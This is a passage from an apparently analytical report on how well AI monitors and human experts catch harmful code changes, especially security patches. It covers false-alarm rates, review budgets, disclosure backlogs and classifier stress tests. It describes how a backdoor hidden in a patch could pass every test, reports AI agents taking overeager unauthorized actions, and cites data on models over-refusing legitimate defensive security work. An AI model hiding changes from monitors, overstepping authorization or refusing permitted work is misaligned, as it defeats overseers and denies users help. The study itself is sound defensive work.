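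In the pilot with GitHub that Wolf and Cochran describe, people did the final checks. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining flaws by hand and worked out a fix for each. The researchers spent about two days on each of the six projects.

A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said that reading and understanding a security report usually takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, the 99 checked reports would take about 50 to 99 hours, and the 9,791 raw findings would have taken at least about 4,900 hours. The pilot therefore spared the maintainers a lot of work, although Microsoft's researchers took on part of it. By 15 November 2026, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release.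 Maintainers need time to fix a flaw and release the fix, even when they have a checked report and a suggested repair.

The pilot is good evidence that checking findings first protects maintainers from noise. It is weaker evidence about testing patches, because the published results don't show how many of the suggested fixes were right the first time.

### What a passing patch can still hide

A working exploit proves that the old code was vulnerable, but it doesn't show whether the fix is correct or whether the author meant harm. If nobody can produce an exploit, the flaw may not exist, or it may be hard to trigger.

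Testing could clear up several doubts a monitor might have about whether the longer repair to the network program is correct. If the header file set NAME_SIZE to 512, a 300-byte name would overflow the 256-byte space and the sanitizer would report it. A one-byte packet would show whether the subtraction can wrap around. It is harder to test whether `packet_len` comes from the operating system, because a fuzzer that calls the function directly supplies the correct length itself. That test has to send packets through the program's real receiving code.

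Exploit tests work well for memory errors because a sanitizer detects them automatically. They work less well for permission flaws. A program that shows a file to the wrong person doesn't crash, so somebody has to decide who should see the file and write a test for it. Al-Maamari's small sample suggests that this difference matters: seven of the 20 patches for permission flaws passed every functional test but remained exploitable, about three times the overall rate. Legitimate permission changes can also look like abuse, so exploit tests are hardest to write for some of the patches that most need them.

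Testing is least useful for judging intent. Suppose whoever wrote the longer repair had also added a line that gives administrator rights to anyone who sends one particular 16-byte name. The exploit would still fail, the regression tests would pass, and the fuzzer would be very unlikely to generate that name. Even if it did, the program wouldn't crash, so the sanitizer would report nothing. Passing the tests shows that the known attack no longer works, but not that the patch added nothing harmful.

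Exploit tests can still catch some attacks. If a project keeps the exploit for every flaw it has fixed and reruns them all on each new change, a diff that simply reverses an old fix, like many of Chen and colleagues' test cases, will fail. Someone other than the author of the new change has to supply the exploits, because the author could otherwise weaken the test along with the code.

Testing first also means running code that nobody has read, as Datadog's automatic checks did in the February 2026 attack. The tests therefore have to run in an isolated environment with no passwords, no access to other systems and no way to merge anything.

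A reviewer can use the same tests to decide where to look. A team can remove each changed line in turn and rerun the exploit and its variants. If an attack now works, the line is part of the repair. Otherwise, the line needs another explanation. This method would single out the hidden administrator rule, but also plenty of harmless edits. Shen and colleagues found that many developers' security fixes also contain unrelated changes. A person still has to decide which of these lines are harmless, but for a short patch that may mean judging two or three lines instead of the whole diff.

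## How much expert review there is and how reliable it is

Testing, risk scores and well-tuned monitors all leave some changes for a person to judge. They therefore depend on an expert who has time to read those changes and will notice an attack if there is one.

### Turning flags into hours

The review time a monitor requires each week is the number of flags it raises multiplied by the average time an expert needs to settle one. The table shows this for the invented company, which has 10,000 diffs and one attack a week, with a monitor that catches 90% of attacks.

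| False-positive rate | Flags a week | Hours at 30 minutes each | Hours at 2 hours each | Hours at 8 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 1% | about 101 | 51 | 202 | 808 |
| 10% on security-sensitive diffs, 0.03% on the rest | about 54 | 27 | 108 | 432 |
| 0.03% | about 4 | 2 | 8 | 32 |

Nobody appears to have published how long it takes to decide whether a flag on a security patch is correct, so the estimates here come from bug reports. The ImageMagick maintainer's estimate of 30 minutes to an hour covers only reading and understanding a report. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool and library with billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) puts the full assessment at "hours to days per issue". He also cites a calculation by the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan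 of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, checking them would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, some 400 times as much as the scan.

The table also leaves out the author's time. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of active work by the author between sending an average change for review and submitting it.

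Suppose the company has one expert, who spends a 40-hour week reviewing flags and needs two hours for each. The expert can then review 20 flags a week, which is the audit budget assumed earlier. A monitor that raises 54 flags in a week exceeds that budget by 34.

If the changes wait for review, 340 of them are in the queue after ten weeks, and a newly flagged change will wait 17 weeks. Nearly all false flags are on security-sensitive diffs, so the queue would hold many honest fixes for flaws that attackers can exploit in the meantime. Delays also start well before the expert runs out of hours. In the simplest queue model, where flags arrive at random, the average time from flag to verdict is h / (1 − u), where h is the average review time and u is the share of the expert's hours that flags take up. With two-hour reviews, the average is four working hours at 10 flags a week and 20 working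 hours, or half a week, at 18.

The expert can instead spend only about 44 minutes on each change, or read 20 changes and let 34 through unread. Which option misses more attacks depends on how much of each review goes to gathering context. Suppose the expert would recognise 60% of flagged attacks given two hours per change. Reading 20 flagged changes at random then catches about 22% of the attacks. Spreading the time evenly also catches 22% if the chance of recognition grows steadily from the first minute. But if the expert needs the first half hour to find the header file, the calling function and the origin of each value, only 14 useful minutes remain, and the share caught falls to about 10%. Because the evidence about a security fix is so often outside the diff, hurried review is probably the worst choice for this kind of code.

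### Reports of flaws outrun repairs

Companies rarely publish their review queues, but open-source projects provide a good record of what happens when there is more security work than qualified people can handle. Anthropic uses its Claude models to scan open-source software for flaws, and pays six outside security firms to check some of the findings before maintainers see them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the headline figures for 22 May 2026, and The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* gives the intermediate steps. The later figures come from the same dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

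| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers after that check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic sent 1,129 of the 1,596 May reports unchecked. It sends such reports when maintainers ask for them, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Help Net Security, following an analysis by the security vendor Tuskira, wrongly calls all 1,596 verified.

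About 6% of the reported flaws had a known patch in May. That figure made the backlog look worse than it was, because many of the reports were only weeks old and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic also accepted that part of the shortfall was real. Several maintainers had told it they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

By November, the share of reported flaws known to be patched had risen to 12%. Recent reporting was by then a weaker excuse for the low share, because the first 1,596 reports were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws in that first group, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of it. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. That patching rate was twice what Tuskira calculated in the spring, but the number of reported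 flaws without a known patch still tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Replies fell behind too. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of reports in May, typically within hours by Tuskira's count, but only 71% in November.

The outside firms are also a bottleneck. They checked about 27 findings a day between May and November. At that rate, they would need nearly three years to check the roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody had yet checked or reported, though Anthropic prioritizes the serious ones and may never send the firms the rest.

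Individual projects describe the same pressure. OpenSSL received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70, according to an article from the project in Infosecurity Magazine. Just over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months led to 43 published vulnerabilities, roughly one in ten. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, reported in May that curl was receiving more than one submission a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that he was spending almost all his working time on them. In one week in April, the curl team received seven reports and eventually confirmed one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*.

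The supply of reviewers can grow, but slowly. Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's security list, says reports rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most of the recent reports were correct, and the list had to bring in more maintainers to handle them. Companies that repair their own code move faster than volunteers. Anthropic reports that customers of its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A company with a paid security team may therefore never see a backlog like the one in open source.

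### Why false alarms are slow to dismiss

All of these figures concern reports of flaws in existing code, and reviewing a flagged patch is different work. The patch is usually short, its author may be available to answer questions, and the reviewer has to consider intent as well as correctness. One observation from OpenSSL applies to both kinds of review. A mistaken report takes about as much expert attention as a correct one, and sometimes more, because it is often harder to show that attackers can't exploit something than that they can.

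In the longer repair to the network program, for example, finding that NAME_SIZE is 512 would be enough to confirm that the patch is dangerous, but to dismiss the flag the reviewer has to settle every doubt about the patch's five lines.

This matters more for a monitor than for OpenSSL, because at the invented company's base rate and a false-positive rate of 1%, fewer than one flag in a hundred is an attack. The reviewer therefore spends almost all of the week clearing innocent patches, so hours per flag should be the time it takes to clear one.

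Stenberg finds that higher-quality reports take more time to assess, but fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Many of the AI-assisted reports he now gets are technically correct but wrong about whether the bug matters for security, and judging that takes someone who knows the code.

### Do people notice a dangerous request?

The largest recent experiment on human attention tested approvals of single commands, which are much simpler than patches. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 professional testers Anthropic hired through a research vendor. They worked in a coding environment built for the study and approved or refused commands an AI agent proposed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

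Testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that Anthropic offers as a replacement for these prompts blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had blocked. Testers and the classifier both blocked 137 commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
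|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person had checked everything the classifier allowed, the number of commands caught would have risen from 937 to 943. People blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. People and the classifier apparently tended to miss the same commands, so adding a human check after an automatic one may help less than you would expect from their separate detection rates.

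With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points, but there are doubts about what the result means. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the figures in the announcement that made it the default. The testers were not working in their own codebases, so they had little to lose from a bad command, and Anthropic doesn't say whether any of them had security training. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands either the testers or the classifier blocked in the experiment, so readers can't weigh the 89% against the false alarms.

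Nobody had told the testers that the command in front of them was suspicious, whereas a security expert who opens a flag knows that a monitor found something wrong and can read its reason. The 13.6% figure is therefore closer to how often an ordinary approver would notice an attack while clicking through routine changes, and it is a poor estimate of how often experts would recognise one in a flagged patch.

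Anthropic found that testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit would explain the drop, but selection might too, because testers who approve everything quickly would reach their fiftieth prompt soonest. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers got that far, or whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random.

Its data from ordinary use suggests that people loosen or turn off checks that interrupt them too often. Almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts turned off. At a company, the equivalent would be a team that gives its monitor a long list of exceptions or stops opening the alerts.

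### How well people review and repair vulnerable code

Reviewers who know they are looking for security flaws do better, but they are still far from perfect. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, as a monitor does when its threshold is lowered.

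In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues had 150 developers review code that contained a vulnerability. Those asked to focus on security were about eight times as likely to find it as those who reviewed the code in the usual way. Giving reviewers a security checklist as well didn't measurably help. A monitor's flag is also an instruction to look at security, so there is good reason to expect flagged review to do better than Anthropic's testers did.

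But people are less careful when an AI system gives them an answer. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026, *Helpful or Harmful?*) are preparing a controlled study of how well developers repair vulnerabilities with and without a language model. They will use hidden security tests to catch what they call "fake fixes", which pass the visible functional tests but leave the vulnerability in place. The main study, with 60 freelance developers, has no published results. In the pilot, eight PhD students each worked on four vulnerabilities, two with GPT-4o mini and two without.

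| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 16 | 16 |
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Passed all security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |

Biolo and colleagues expected more fake fixes with the model, but they found none with it and two without it, a difference well within chance. The participants' comments are more informative. Many knew little about the databases or vulnerabilities involved and said they had trusted the model's output with little checking.

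Earlier experiments summarised by Biolo and colleagues gave mixed results on whether AI help makes code less secure. Perry and colleagues found that 47 participants wrote less secure code with an AI assistant on four out of five tasks, but rated it as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences in a study of 58 participants doing a single task in C. Serafini and colleagues set up ChatGPT to recommend MD5, an obsolete way of protecting passwords, to 76 participants, and neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame their reliance on its advice. A reviewer may therefore check a patch more carefully when a monitor flags it, but trust it too readily when a model confidently explains why it is fine.

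None of these studies tested experts on flagged patches in code they maintain. Such experts would presumably do better than students or hired freelancers, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Are AI-written changes getting less review?

If growing volume wears reviewers down, the effect should be visible in public projects, where AI agents now submit many of the changes. The records are hard to interpret, however. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed GitHub pull requests over time in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, projects merged over half of agent-written pull requests without any human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward 14%, the usual figure for human-written pull requests. Developers seem to have trusted agents at first and then started checking their work.

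For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent for it, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

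*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined more than 2,000 repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. About 80% of merged pull requests with no sign of AI use had a formal review from someone other than the author, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few prolific people may account for it. The rate fell below 30% for accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools.

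Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 46% of its initial level where there was no sign of AI use, and to 36% where there was. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code submissions rose by 183%, to nearly three times as much code. Multiplying the two suggests that the total number of comments held steady or rose slightly. This estimate is rough because it combines a median for contributors with an average for comments, but it is consistent with reviewers spreading a fixed amount of attention over more code.

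A drop in review comments could also have harmless causes. AI-written code may contain more lines that need no comment, and automated reviewers may now catch the small mistakes that people used to point out. Comment counts don't show whether reviewers missed anything.

Bhati also cites an estimate by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that autonomous coding agents raised developers' commits by 180% but software releases by only 30%. The gap suggests a bottleneck after the code is written, which could be in review, testing or deployment.

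### Would fewer flags make each review better?

The case for rare false alarms depends on experts reviewing each flag more carefully when there are fewer of them. The simplest reason to expect this is that they would have more time for each one. An expert with 40 hours can spend two hours on each of 20 flags but only 24 minutes on each of 100. The decline in Anthropic's experiment also supports this, subject to the reservation about selection. In ordinary use of Claude Code, users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual commands, which suggests that people engage more with occasional large decisions than with frequent small ones. But a rejected plan is weak evidence of careful review, since users often reject plans because they want something else, and Anthropic doesn't report how many rejections were warranted.

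Experiments on visual search give a more specific reason. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task meant to resemble screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments suggested that much of the effect occurs because people become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

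These proportions match two of the invented monitors described earlier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 1% of flags are attacks, and at 0.009% about half are. If the same miss rates applied to reading patches, experts who opened every flag would catch 70% of the flagged attacks in the first case and 93% in the second. With the lower false-positive rate, the monitor's own detection rate could fall from 90% to about 68% before the company caught fewer attacks overall. But people searched those images in seconds, and an expert who spends two hours tracing a value through a program may be much less affected by how rare attacks are.

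Accountability may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. It is easier to hold a reviewer responsible for 20 verdicts a week than for 1,000.

curl tried cutting the load directly. As Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, recounts, the project accepted no vulnerability reports during July 2026. Within days the maintainers felt relieved, and they went back to reviewing pull requests that the reports had pushed aside. This is good evidence that one kind of security work crowds out another. It doesn't show that the reviews themselves became more accurate, and several maintainers were also on holiday.

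In October, curl brought forward a release because a single report described a high-severity flaw, only the third since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*). The release also fixes 21 less severe flaws. The project could not have gone on ignoring its reports. A team that discards reports or flags to reduce its load has to be sure that none of them points to a serious flaw.

Reducing the number of flags may also save less time than expected, because the false alarms that are easiest to remove are usually the ones an expert could have dismissed quickly. Suppose that 80 of 100 weekly flags take ten minutes each to review and the other 20 take three hours each, for a total of about 73 hours. Removing the 80 easy flags would cut the number of flags by 80% but the work by only 18%. Reviewers would be interrupted less often, and a higher share of the flags they saw would be real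 attacks. But the remaining 20 flags, which are likely to include most of the security fixes, would still take 60 hours to review.

No published study has varied the number of flags and measured how many attacks security reviewers then caught. A company could do this itself by slipping known malicious diffs into the review queue, in an environment where nobody can merge them. This would show how many its experts miss. It might also help them miss fewer, since Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, kept people more alert when targets became rare again. Reviewing planted diffs would leave less time for real flags. Five a week, at two hours each, would take up a quarter of one expert's time.

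## Whether results on ordinary tasks hold for security patches

A company usually measures its monitor's false-positive rate on its ordinary mix of changes. If honest security fixes get higher suspicion scores than other harmless work, that rate will underestimate false alarms for a team that writes only security patches. Raising the threshold for that team may correct this, but only if attacks on security code also score higher.

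### One threshold, one point on the curve

A monitor's safety-usefulness curve plots harmful changes stopped against useful work retained, and each threshold gives one point on the curve. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless changes and 75% of harmful ones, and the company blocks every flagged change, it keeps 99% of the useful work and stops 75% of the harmful changes. Researchers use such curves to compare ways of overseeing AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

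An audit budget also sets the monitor's threshold. If experts have time to review ten changes out of 1,000 and take the ten with the highest scores, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Harmless changes that the experts clear still go through, so false alarms take up expert time instead of blocking useful work. But the company stops fewer attacks than the monitor flags if the experts mistakenly clear some of them. For example, if the monitor flags 75% of attacks and experts recognise 60% of those, the company stops 45% of attacks.

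### The same threshold on security fixes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monitor's scores average 0 for ordinary honest diffs, 1 for honest security fixes and 3 for harmful changes. Within each group, the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them lie within one point of the group's average.

The company tests the monitor on ordinary diffs and sets the threshold at 2.33, which flags 1% of them. This threshold is 0.67 below the average score of harmful changes, so the monitor catches 75% of them. But it is only 1.33 above the average score of security fixes, so the monitor also flags 9.2% of those. To flag only 1% of security fixes, the company has to raise the threshold to 3.33.

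| Threshold | Ordinary diffs flagged | Honest security fixes flagged | Harmful changes flagged | Review time for 1,000 honest fixes, at an hour per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 9.2% | 75% | 92 hours |
| 3.33 | 0.04% | 1% | 37% | 10 hours |

A patch team that planned ten hours of review based on the test with ordinary diffs would need 92 hours to catch the same share of attacks. In ten hours, it would catch about half as many.

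The tradeoff depends on the distance s between the centres of the harmless and harmful scores, measured in standard deviations:

detection rate = Φ(s − z)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is how far the threshold lies above the harmless centre. At a false-positive rate of 1%, z is 2.33. The distance is 3 for ordinary diffs and 2 for security fixes, which gives two curves.

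| False-positive rate | Detection at a distance of 3 | Detection at a distance of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46% | 14% |
| 1% | 75% | 37% |
| 5% | 91% | 64% |
| 10% | 96% | 76% |

The drop in detection is greatest at low false-positive rates. At a 10% false-positive rate, the monitor catches four-fifths as many attacks on security code as on ordinary code, but at 0.1% it catches less than a third as many. Because attacks are rare, companies need such low rates, so they would see most of this drop.

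### When a new threshold is enough

Now suppose that the scores of harmful changes to security code centre on 4 instead of 3. Perhaps the monitor adds a point to any change that touches a login check, harmful or not. Honest fixes and attacks are then 3 points apart again, and a threshold of 3.33 flags 1% of the fixes and 75% of the attacks. The company can solve the problem by giving security code its own threshold, which is a form of recalibration.

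Recalibration therefore works when all the scores shift together. It can't make up for a loss of separation between harmful and harmless code, because changing the threshold only trades false alarms against missed detections.

A company can't tell these two cases apart by looking at honest patches. In both, the old threshold flags 9.2% of honest fixes and the new one flags 1%. The team sees its false alarms fall to the expected level and might conclude that the monitor works as well as before, when it now misses 63% of attacks instead of 25%.

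To find out, the team has to run the monitor on harmful changes to security code. Thirty or forty would usually be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 75% from one of 37%, and a team can make them by reversing old fixes. Real attackers may disguise their changes better, so the measured detection rate would probably be too high. Setting the new threshold takes more examples, because if a team chooses one that flags three of 300 honest fixes, the true false-positive rate could still be from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

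A company whose monitor has lost separation needs to improve the monitor's judgment or make it more consistent. Reasoning before the verdict seems to help Anthropic's classifier for agent actions. Its second stage, which does this reasoning, cuts the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, while the share of overeager actions stopped falls from 93.4% to 83%. If the scores followed bell curves like those above, raising the first stage's threshold enough to reach 0.4% would have cut the share of overeager actions stopped to 59%. This estimate is rough because it relies on 52 overeager actions.

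Inconsistent scores also make it harder to separate attacks from honest fixes. When Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard twice on 44 pull requests, its verdict changed in up to a quarter of them. If half of the variance in a monitor's scores came from chance variation between runs, averaging four runs would increase a distance of 2 to about 2.5. The monitor could then catch 75% of attacks while flagging 3.2% of honest fixes instead of 9.2%, and the patch team would need 32 hours instead of 92. But averaging wouldn't help if the monitor made the same mistake every time, for instance because it wasn't given the header file that sets NAME_SIZE.

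### Anthropic's classifier on ambiguous requests

An independent test of Anthropic's classifier provides the clearest evidence that error rates can change with the task. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left some doubt about what the agent was allowed to do. The requests covered four routine operations tasks: cleaning up code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. Ji and colleagues varied how precisely the user named the target, how many objects the action could affect, and whether it took place in a low-risk development system or a shared one where mistakes would do more damage. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the design and gives the full counts.

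The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus, with human checks, judged whether the user had authorised each one. In the table, "harmless" means authorised and "harmful" means unauthorised or overeager. The counts in the last row are calculated from the published percentages.

| Test | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary traffic and real overeager actions | 0.4% of 10,000 | 17% of 52 |
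| Stress test, all actions | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 115 of 142 (81.0%) |
| Stress test, only actions the classifier judged | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) |

The false-positive rate of 19.8% is about 50 times Anthropic's 0.4%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Anthropic sampled its employees' everyday work, most of which was presumably easy to judge, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. They attribute the higher miss rate to the different workload and don't see it as contradicting Anthropic's figure.

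The two rates also have different denominators. The 111 harmless actions in the stress test include 42 edits to project files, which skip the classifier and so can't be false positives. Counting them lowers the false positive rate, which was 31.9% on the harmless actions the classifier checked. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 calls include actions that skip the classifier.

Both results can be true of the same classifier. If it blocks 31.9% of harmless actions in ambiguous situations, such situations can make up at most about 1.3% of Anthropic's ordinary traffic, because otherwise the overall rate would exceed 0.4%. The gap between the two rates matters much more to a team that works only in such situations than to a company that encounters them occasionally.

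Most worryingly, the classifier blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised actions it judged (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%). On these requests, a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. Lowering the threshold would probably have blocked more of both. In the terms of the invented example, the scores shifted and also stopped separating the two kinds of action.

The classifier blocked 9.2% of harmless actions in low-risk settings (6 of 65) and 34.8% in high-risk ones (16 of 46). It missed 77.6% of unauthorised actions that affected many objects and 94.4% of those that affected one. It seems to have reacted to signs that a mistake would be serious, even though these don't show whether the user had agreed to the action. A code monitor could make the same error by flagging an honest change to a login check because mistakes in that code are dangerous.

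The stress test can't provide a false-positive rate for patches. It tested commands instead of diffs and used a single agent model. It also took several actions from some sessions, so the 69 harmless actions aren't fully independent. Even if they were, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 44%.

The classifier has also changed since Ji and colleagues published their results in April 2026. In August, Anthropic reported that it had given the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public, after the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't publish a new false-positive rate, so a lower threshold could explain some of the improvement. But on attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A lower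 threshold alone wouldn't cause new misses, so the extra context probably changed how the classifier ranked the attacks, though chance variation between runs could also explain them.

### False alarms by kind of change

Researchers can check directly whether a rate measured on ordinary tasks holds for security patches by measuring it separately for each kind of change, but few have done so.

The best breakdown comes from Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026). In *Not In My Git Yard*, they tested Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors by running the code. Lily feeds generated inputs to the new version of a program for ten minutes and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system such as opening a file. It flags a change if an input produces a combination of calls that is unusual for the new version and that the old version didn't produce from the same input. They ran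 Lily 20 times on each of 432 harmless commits and 50 harmless releases, which bundle many commits together.

| Rule | False alarms on commits | False alarms on releases |
|---|---|---|
| Flag behaviour that is new | 10% | 58% |
| Flag behaviour that is unusual | 14% | 20% |
| Flag only behaviour that is both (Lily) | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Lily's false-positive rate was about 20 times as high on releases as on commits. But 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases came from two releases of libsndfile, a sound library, both of which Lily flagged in every run. The rate on the other 48 releases was about 0.3%, so another set of 50 releases could give a very different overall rate.

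The 17 false alarms on commits were also concentrated. They came from seven of the 432 commits, and four large merges in the programming language PHP accounted for 12 of them. The commit most like a security patch was a debugging fix in the language Lua that reorganised how the program manages memory. Lily wrongly flagged it in three of 20 runs.

The first two rows show why it helps to know what triggers a monitor. The rule that flagged anything new did far worse on releases than on commits, because a release introduces much more new behaviour. The rule that flagged unusual behaviour did only slightly worse. If deleted checks or edits near passwords trigger a monitor, a team can expect more false alarms on security fixes. False alarms are harder to predict when the monitor is a language model, because nobody has written down the rule it follows.

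Some evidence comes from language models' refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made while defending computer systems in a competition. All the requests were legitimate, so any refusal was a kind of false positive. Three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but the rate varied widely between tasks.

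| Defensive task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

System hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them, is the closest of these tasks to patching. The models refused hardening requests more than three times as often as the average request. A test on log analysis alone would have found no false positives.

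Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Students who said they had permission were also refused more often, at 21.8% compared with 11.6%. The claims of permission probably made refusals more likely, because the rate fell to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues removed them from requests for the same tasks. Students may also have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something sensitive, which could explain some of the difference. A monitor might likewise be more likely to flag a patch when an honest programmer explains it at length.

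This is only an analogy to code monitoring. The models date from 2024, they were deciding whether to help rather than whether a diff was malicious, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers as refusals. Still, the result is direct evidence that a language model's false-positive rate on security work can be several times its average.

Human maintainers also treat security changes differently from other changes, at least when certain coding agents write them. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that projects merged 58.6% of Claude Code's security pull requests and 73.6% of its others. OpenAI's Codex had no such gap, and projects merged 86.6% of its security pull requests. The agents do different work, since 68.7% of Claude Code's security pull requests added security features, while about half of those from GitHub's Copilot fixed vulnerabilities. Maintainers may also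 be right to decline a pull request. But the difference between agents suggests that a false-positive rate measured on one agent's patches may not hold for another's.

Chen and colleagues' results on real security fixes are the most relevant, and they suggest only modest separation between harmful and honest changes. PRGuard blocked 8% to 10% of honest fixes, and it caught 43 of 63 harmful changes with GPT-5.5 and 49 with DeepSeek v4-pro. If its judgments came from scores that follow a bell curve, the distance between the two groups would be about 1.8 with GPT-5.5 and 2.2 with DeepSeek, so the invented figure of 2 for security code is plausible. But without results for ordinary diffs, we can't tell whether PRGuard would do better on them.

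The false positives may also depend on the kind of fix. In seven pairs, the harmful version was a real fix with one protective change left out, and GPT-5.5 blocked two of the seven complete fixes. It blocked three in the 37 pairs made by reversing part of a fix. A monitor might be expected to confuse an incomplete fix with a complete one because they look much alike, but seven pairs are far too few to establish a difference.

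A team can measure its own error rates if it samples each kind of change separately. Jarmak describes a stream with 950 routine items, 30 borderline ones and 20 defects. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak instead suggests taking 40 of each kind and reweighting the results to match the real mix. For a code monitor, the three groups could be ordinary diffs, honest security fixes and harmful changes to security code.

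### Dividing the review budget

A company that gives security code its own threshold also has to decide how much of its experts' time to spend there. Suppose it merges any change that its experts don't reach. For each change, let p be the probability that it is harmful, L the damage that a review would prevent if it is, and h the hours the review takes. The expected benefit of an hour of review is then:

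pL / h

If an hour spent reviewing one change prevents $1,000 of expected damage and an hour on another prevents $4,000, the company gains $3,000 by moving the hour from the first to the second. It can keep making such swaps until the experts are reviewing the changes with the highest pL / h, the expected damage prevented per hour. Reviewing changes in descending order of pL / h therefore prevents the most damage. This rule is exact if experts can divide their time freely, and very nearly exact if each review is short compared with the whole time budget.

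| Invented change | p | L | h | pL / h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short patch to a public image parser | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | 15 minutes | $4,000 |
| Patch to a public login service | 0.2% | $2,000,000 | 2 hours | $2,000 |
| Odd edit to an internal report | 1% | $50,000 | 30 minutes | $1,000 |

Of the three changes, the one least likely to be harmful is the best to review first. Ranking them by suspicion alone would reverse the order.

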